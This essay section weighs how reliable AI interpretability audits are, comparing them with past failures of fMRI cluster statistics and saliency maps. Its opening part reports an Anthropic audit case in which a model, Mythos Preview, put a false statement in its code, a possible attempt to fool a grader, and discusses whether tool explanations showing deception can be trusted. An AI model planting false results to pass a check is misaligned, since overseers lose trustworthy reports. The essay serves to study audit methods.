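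### Misreadings, near misses and suspicions

Documenting a misreading requires a record of what someone concluded and evidence that the conclusion was wrong. Few cases from actual use meet this standard. The mislabeled coffee and climate features don't count, because researchers found them while looking for bad labels, and nobody is known to have acted on those labels.

Researchers have had to correct their earlier confidence in feature labels. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how, by 2024 and 2025, they found that features they had thought precise were much vaguer. A feature for "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results. The essay treats this as a general pattern and does not trace what any one error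 led to.

Anthropic's examples don't establish the claim in The Decoder's headline that models are "now faking their own reasoning traces". In the macro case, Mythos Preview put a false statement in its code, while its written reasoning left out any thought of a grader, which is different from faking the reasoning. The Decoder also presents the attempt to deceive as a fact, although the evidence for the motive was the NLA's explanation. In the same article, it reports that NLA explanations get general topics right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Casper complained about a similar mistake with higher stakes, in letters to politicians that described interpretability as solved.

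The method wrongly counted the two Claude Code transcripts as suspicions of a test, and the researchers found the real explanation by reading them. A pipeline that reported only the 4% would have left the mistake in the total. In the rigged calculator case, the NLA's explanations referred to deception, which someone could have misread as evidence that the model planned to mislead the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.

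The motive behind Mythos Preview's false variable is still only suspected. The explanations fit the code well, but an account invented by a language model that had learned to write about what other models are thinking would also fit well. On the evidence in the announcement, the Alzheimer's biomarkers are also only suspected until an independent study confirms or refutes them.

Anthropic later revised its documented July diagnosis, but the error didn't come from misreading an interpretability tool. If anything, the case counts in the tools' favor, since the later analysis that included activations led to a less comfortable answer for the company.

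### What stays out of public view

The small number of documented misreadings is weak evidence that misreadings are rare, because an error becomes public only if someone discovers it and publishes it. For illustration, if a company makes 20 errors in a year, discovers 10% of them and publishes 20% of those, the expected number of published errors is 0.4 (20 × 0.1 × 0.2). There is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that it publishes none.

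Outside assessors can raise both shares, depending on the terms they work under. Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters for routine use because an employee might mention in conversation that nobody checked a result, which is the kind of fact no document would record.

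Release documents mostly record that a tool was used and what it found. They are less suited to showing which explanations a reviewer glanced at and accepted, or which alarms a team stopped reading. The audit of Opus 4.6 is unusually informative because the researchers reported how many Claude Code transcripts the method flagged and what they found when they inspected them. Outsiders therefore know that both of those alarms were false, at least by the researchers' own reading.

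A laboratory could publish the same figures for a whole audit: how many outputs the tool produced, how many a person compared with independent evidence, and how many of those failed. If an auditor checked a random 100 of 2,000 flagged transcripts and rejected 15, readers could estimate that about 300 of the flags were wrong, with an interval from roughly 170 to 470. Checking 100 of the unflagged transcripts as well would give some idea of what the tool had missed. But if only one in a thousand of those contained a real problem, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

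## Earlier cases: brain-scan statistics and saliency maps

Companies have relied on today's interpretability tools for only a few years, and outsiders hear about few of the resulting mistakes. Two older analysis tools have a longer public record. Brain researchers used standard statistical software for over two decades before anyone tested it thoroughly on real scans. Image researchers adopted saliency maps, which mark the pixels said to drive a classifier, years before anyone tested them on a network with random weights.

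### How software finds "active" brain regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby brain cells. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures each one every few seconds while a person does a task. A software package such as SPM, FSL or AFNI then corrects for head movement, blurs the images slightly and, in group studies, fits every brain to a common template. For each voxel, the package predicts how the signal would change if that part of the brain responded to the task, and tests whether the measured signal followed the prediction. Voxels that pass appear as colored patches on a picture of a brain.

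A brain-activation map doesn't show how many tests the software ran. The software tests each voxel, and a typical volume has about 130,000. If nothing in the volume responds to the task, each voxel still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing a threshold of p < 0.001, so about 130 will pass. The two main corrections limit different error rates. One limits the familywise error rate, the chance of any false positive in the volume, usually to 5%. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported voxels that are false positives.

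In 2009 the psychologist Craig Bennett and his colleagues reported in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that they had put a dead salmon in a scanner, shown it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Without a correction, at a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, SPM found one active region in the fish's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. With either correction, no active regions remained, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

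### Why researchers skipped the correction

Statisticians had recognized the problem by 1992, and every major package offered a correction. The salmon team found that 143 of 490 studies published in five journals in 2008 (29%) still did not use one. Neither did 33 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session.

Many brain-scan studies relied on a rule of thumb that accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels that each passed p < 0.001. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, traced its usual justification to a 1995 study of two-dimensional slices, whose result doesn't apply to three-dimensional volumes. The right minimum cluster size also varies between datasets. Two groups using the same software calculated minimums of 10 and 81 voxels.

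Correction also makes researchers miss some real signals. Bennett and colleagues simulated an image of 10,000 pixels, 2,500 of which contained a real signal. An uncorrected threshold of p < 0.05 found 80% of the signal, but about 375 of the 7,500 empty pixels should pass it too. The strictest correction removed every false positive but found only 16% of the signal. A correction that limited the false discovery rate to 5% found 54%.

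A false finding was also hard to remove once published. As a graduate student, Michael Miller, one of the salmon researchers, looked for brain regions that respond differently to true and false memories. Another group was running a similar study with a different type of scanner, and the two studies found small regions in different places. Miller's disappeared after correction, and he never published them. The other group published its uncorrected results in a major journal. Later studies reported more patterns, nearly all uncorrected, and other researchers had trouble reproducing them.

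### The correction that also failed

Researchers who did correct mostly chose a method called cluster inference. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a starting threshold, then asks whether any clump of surviving voxels is larger than chance would produce. The answer depends on how closely the noise in one voxel follows the noise in its neighbors. SPM and FSL assumed that this correlation falls with the distance d along a bell-shaped curve:

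ρ(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

If σ is 5 millimetres, the assumed correlation between the noise at two points is 0.14 when they are 10 millimetres apart and practically zero at 20. In real scans, the correlation falls much more slowly with distance. The method also assumed that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, which it isn't. As a result, noise produced larger clumps than the software allowed for.

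Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) measured the consequences in *Cluster failure*, using resting scans of 499 healthy people. They made up task timings, drew random groups of people and ran 3 million analyses with the three packages. Nobody had done the task, so any "activation" was false, and with a correct method only 5% of analyses would contain one. The table combines results from the published study with some from *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version.

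| Method | Analyses with a false positive (should be 5%) |
|---|---|
| Each voxel tested separately, with familywise correction | About 5% or less |
| Clusters, starting threshold 0.001 | Usually above 5%, but much closer to it |
| Clusters, starting threshold 0.01 | 13% to 31% in one common setup, 70% in the worst |
| Rule of thumb (0.001 and about ten voxels) | 50% to 90% with most of the software |
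| Permutation test | About 5% for comparisons of two groups, sometimes more for a single group |

A permutation test shuffles the data many times, for example by reassigning people to groups at random, and records the largest clump after each shuffle. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise.

Software defaults largely determined who was exposed to the fault. SPM's default starting threshold was 0.001 and FSL's was 0.01. In the NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, tabulated the thresholds in 480 published studies. Of the 68 FSL studies, 53 used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 SPM studies.

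Cluster inference dates from a 1994 paper by Karl Friston and colleagues, so the fault persisted for about 22 years. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), Guillaume Flandin and Friston, who work on SPM, called the failure at low thresholds "well known", because the underlying approximations hold only at high ones. Developers may have known this, but dozens of the studies Nichols tabulated used low thresholds. Flandin and Friston note that new researchers enter the field without knowing these foundations.

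Testing on real scans was too expensive until laboratories began to share them, so earlier tests mostly used simulated noise. A simulation can't show that the software's assumptions are wrong if it makes the same assumptions. While comparing packages, Eklund and colleagues also found a programming error that had been in AFNI for 15 years. They could find it because AFNI's code was public. Fixing the error reduced the false-positive rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one test and from 11.5% to 8.6% in another, although news reports concentrated on it.

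### How many studies were affected

The published article seemed to imply that the fault affected all 40,000 fMRI studies in the literature. Nichols regretted the number and made a rough estimate of his own. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used cluster inference, and 24% of those had a starting threshold of 0.01 or looser:

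40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

Another 13,000 or so studies had made no correction at all. The journal at first declined to publish an erratum because it corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) also conceded that quoting the worst case, 70%, had given too pessimistic a view. *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), by Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, gave a later estimate of about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

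Flandin and Friston objected that the made-up task had the same timing for everyone, so any drift shared by all the scans could be mistaken for a response. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary on the study that the results also depend on the voxel size to which the software converts the scans. Eklund and colleagues had used the default size. In their 2018 study, Eklund and colleagues tried new timings, including one that differed from person to person, and the false-positive rates did not improve.

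The researchers found that their null data were not entirely null. In scans from Oulu, Finland, the signal near a large vein sometimes matched the made-up timings in many people at once, which misled even the permutation test. The false-positive rate fell to 5% only after they cleaned the scans with software retrained on the Oulu data and changed how they ran the test.

### Which repairs took hold

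All three packages now support permutation tests, and AFNI has an option that allows for the slower fall in correlation. Reporting has also improved. According to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, 59% of 241 papers published between 2007 and 2012 reported a formal correction, compared with 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017.

Some researchers kept using lenient thresholds and cited an article that recommended them. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examines 225 papers that cite that article. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 followed its recommendations exactly. Another 78 used a different uncorrected threshold with a minimum cluster size.

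### Seventy teams and one dataset

Two laboratories can both use correct statistics and still reach different conclusions. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team tested nine hypotheses about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular aspect of the task. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably, even among teams whose brain maps were very similar at an intermediate stage of the analysis.

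This variation had presumably existed for as long as fMRI itself. A single team sees only its own result, so measuring the variation required comparing many teams. Package developers also had no bug to fix, since each analysis choice could be reasonable by itself. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers run and report several analyses of the same data, much as Regnault compared thermometers. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, released results from 24 typical pipelines on 1,080 people, and they still describe the root causes of the variation as an open question.

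### Saliency maps and the randomization test

The simplest saliency map asks how much the network's score S for a class, such as "bird", would change if one pixel xᵢ changed slightly:

Mᵢ = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

The software colors each pixel by Mᵢ. These maps are often speckled, so researchers devised versions that look cleaner. Guided backpropagation (2014) discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers, and Guided Grad-CAM combines the two.

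In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original by eye and with similarity measures. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the answers.

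Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when they randomized the upper layers, which hold most of what a network has learned about classes. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave mixed results, because the image remained visible in the map. The researchers noted that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces similar pictures. Users had taken a crisp outline of a bird as evidence that the network had recognized the bird.

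The fault in guided backpropagation had persisted for about four years. The maps looked right, and few users had reason to make a second map from a broken network for comparison. Researchers soon found other weaknesses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a 2019 demonstration that someone can alter an image to change its map arbitrarily without changing the network's output.

Researchers have criticized the randomization test too. In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the choice of images had confounded it, because good maps of two different networks will look alike if the object is the only thing in the picture that any network could use. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that randomizing a network's upper layers tends to leave strong activations in the lower layers influential, so a correct map should change only partly. They also found that uninformative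 maps can score well on the test. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a map, but passing it is weak evidence that the map is right.

### Heat maps in medicine

One of the best-known successes of saliency maps came in radiology. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but often did worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray, which differ between hospitals. The researchers also had evidence that didn't depend on the maps, having shown that the network could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly.

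In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied eight saliency-map methods to chest X-rays and checked whether the maps located the disease, changed when the model's weights were randomized, and stayed consistent between similar models. Every method failed at least one test, and all of them located disease less well than networks trained for that purpose. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease significantly less well than the radiologists.

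These studies don't show whether misleading maps changed anyone's treatment. A map that locates the disease poorly can also be an accurate picture of a network that relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. A radiologist can compare the map with the X-ray, but an engineer can't check a feature label downloaded by a script in the same way.

People may also overestimate how much explanations help. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people online which of two models better predicted rental prices. Participants saw bar charts of each input's importance, not saliency maps. Those shown charts from SHAP, the package in Kaur's study, chose correctly 61.6% of the time. A placebo group shown random bars chose correctly 54.8% of the time, probably because some picked the model with the smaller displayed error.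 Measured against chance (50%) instead of the placebo group, SHAP's benefit would have looked like 11.6 points rather than about 7.

### Four comparisons with today's tools

| | Brain-scan statistics | Saliency maps | Tools for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | Resting scans, expensive and not quite empty | The same network with random weights | Random or partly trained copies of the model |
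| Known right answer | None for a real brain | Sometimes, such as a radiologist's outline | Behaviors that researchers plant |
| Time before a thorough test | About 22 years for cluster inference | About 4 years for guided backpropagation | Months for natural language autoencoders |
| What the results fed into | Mostly further research | Research, including medical research | Audits before release and investigations of incidents |

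Null models are easier to obtain for language models than for brain scans. Eklund and colleagues needed hundreds of volunteers and shared data from several countries, whereas anyone can randomize an open language model in minutes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists finer options, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy, each of which tests something different. Yet such checks still aren't routine. Adebayo and colleagues published their test in 2018, but Heap and colleagues didn't find until 2025 that popular scores for feature labels could be about as high on random networks as on trained ones.

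Researchers can also test a tool against a known answer more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can plant a behavior in the model, although planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. The dead salmon was a simple case because everyone knew the right answer and a standard correction removed the error. No such correction exists when two circuits explain a model equally well.

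Companies now start depending on a new method much sooner after learning of it. Outsiders tested natural language autoencoders within months, compared with 22 years for the brain-scan statistics, but Anthropic had already used the method in an audit.

Brain scans and interpretability audits also inform different decisions. Critics complained that fMRI had little clinical relevance, which limited the harm from wrongly identifying a brain region as active. Most of the harm fell on other researchers, who spent years trying to extend findings that may have been false. An error in an interpretability audit, however, could affect the release of a model that millions of people use.

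### What became of brain imaging

Brain imaging went on to produce sound science despite its early routine use. Tests of individual voxels held up in Eklund and colleagues' analyses, and Flandin and Friston interpreted the results as supporting the standard approach when researchers use a high threshold. Roughly nine in ten studies had not used the worst setting. Eklund and colleagues think findings based on large clusters, with p-values far below 0.05, could survive reanalysis. Early use also helped expose the fault, because the scans that revealed it came from laboratories that had used fMRI for years.

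The recovery was incomplete. Eklund and colleagues say that nobody will know which weak findings were real, because most laboratories didn't archive their data. Benjamin Turner and colleagues found only modest replicability at typical sample sizes and argued for studies with perhaps more than 100 people. In 2020 the Duke neuroscientist Ahmad Hariri, who had scanned 1,300 students to look for signs of mental illness, concluded that a second scan wouldn't show the same patterns in each student. He told Duke Today (2020) that this branch of fMRI could "go extinct" unless researchers solved the problem.

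Brain researchers could also use a better test from 2016 to answer a question from 1994, because human brains hadn't changed in the meantime. But AI companies replace their models within months, so a correction that took four years, as it did for guided backpropagation, would come long after the company had acted on the audit and retired the model.
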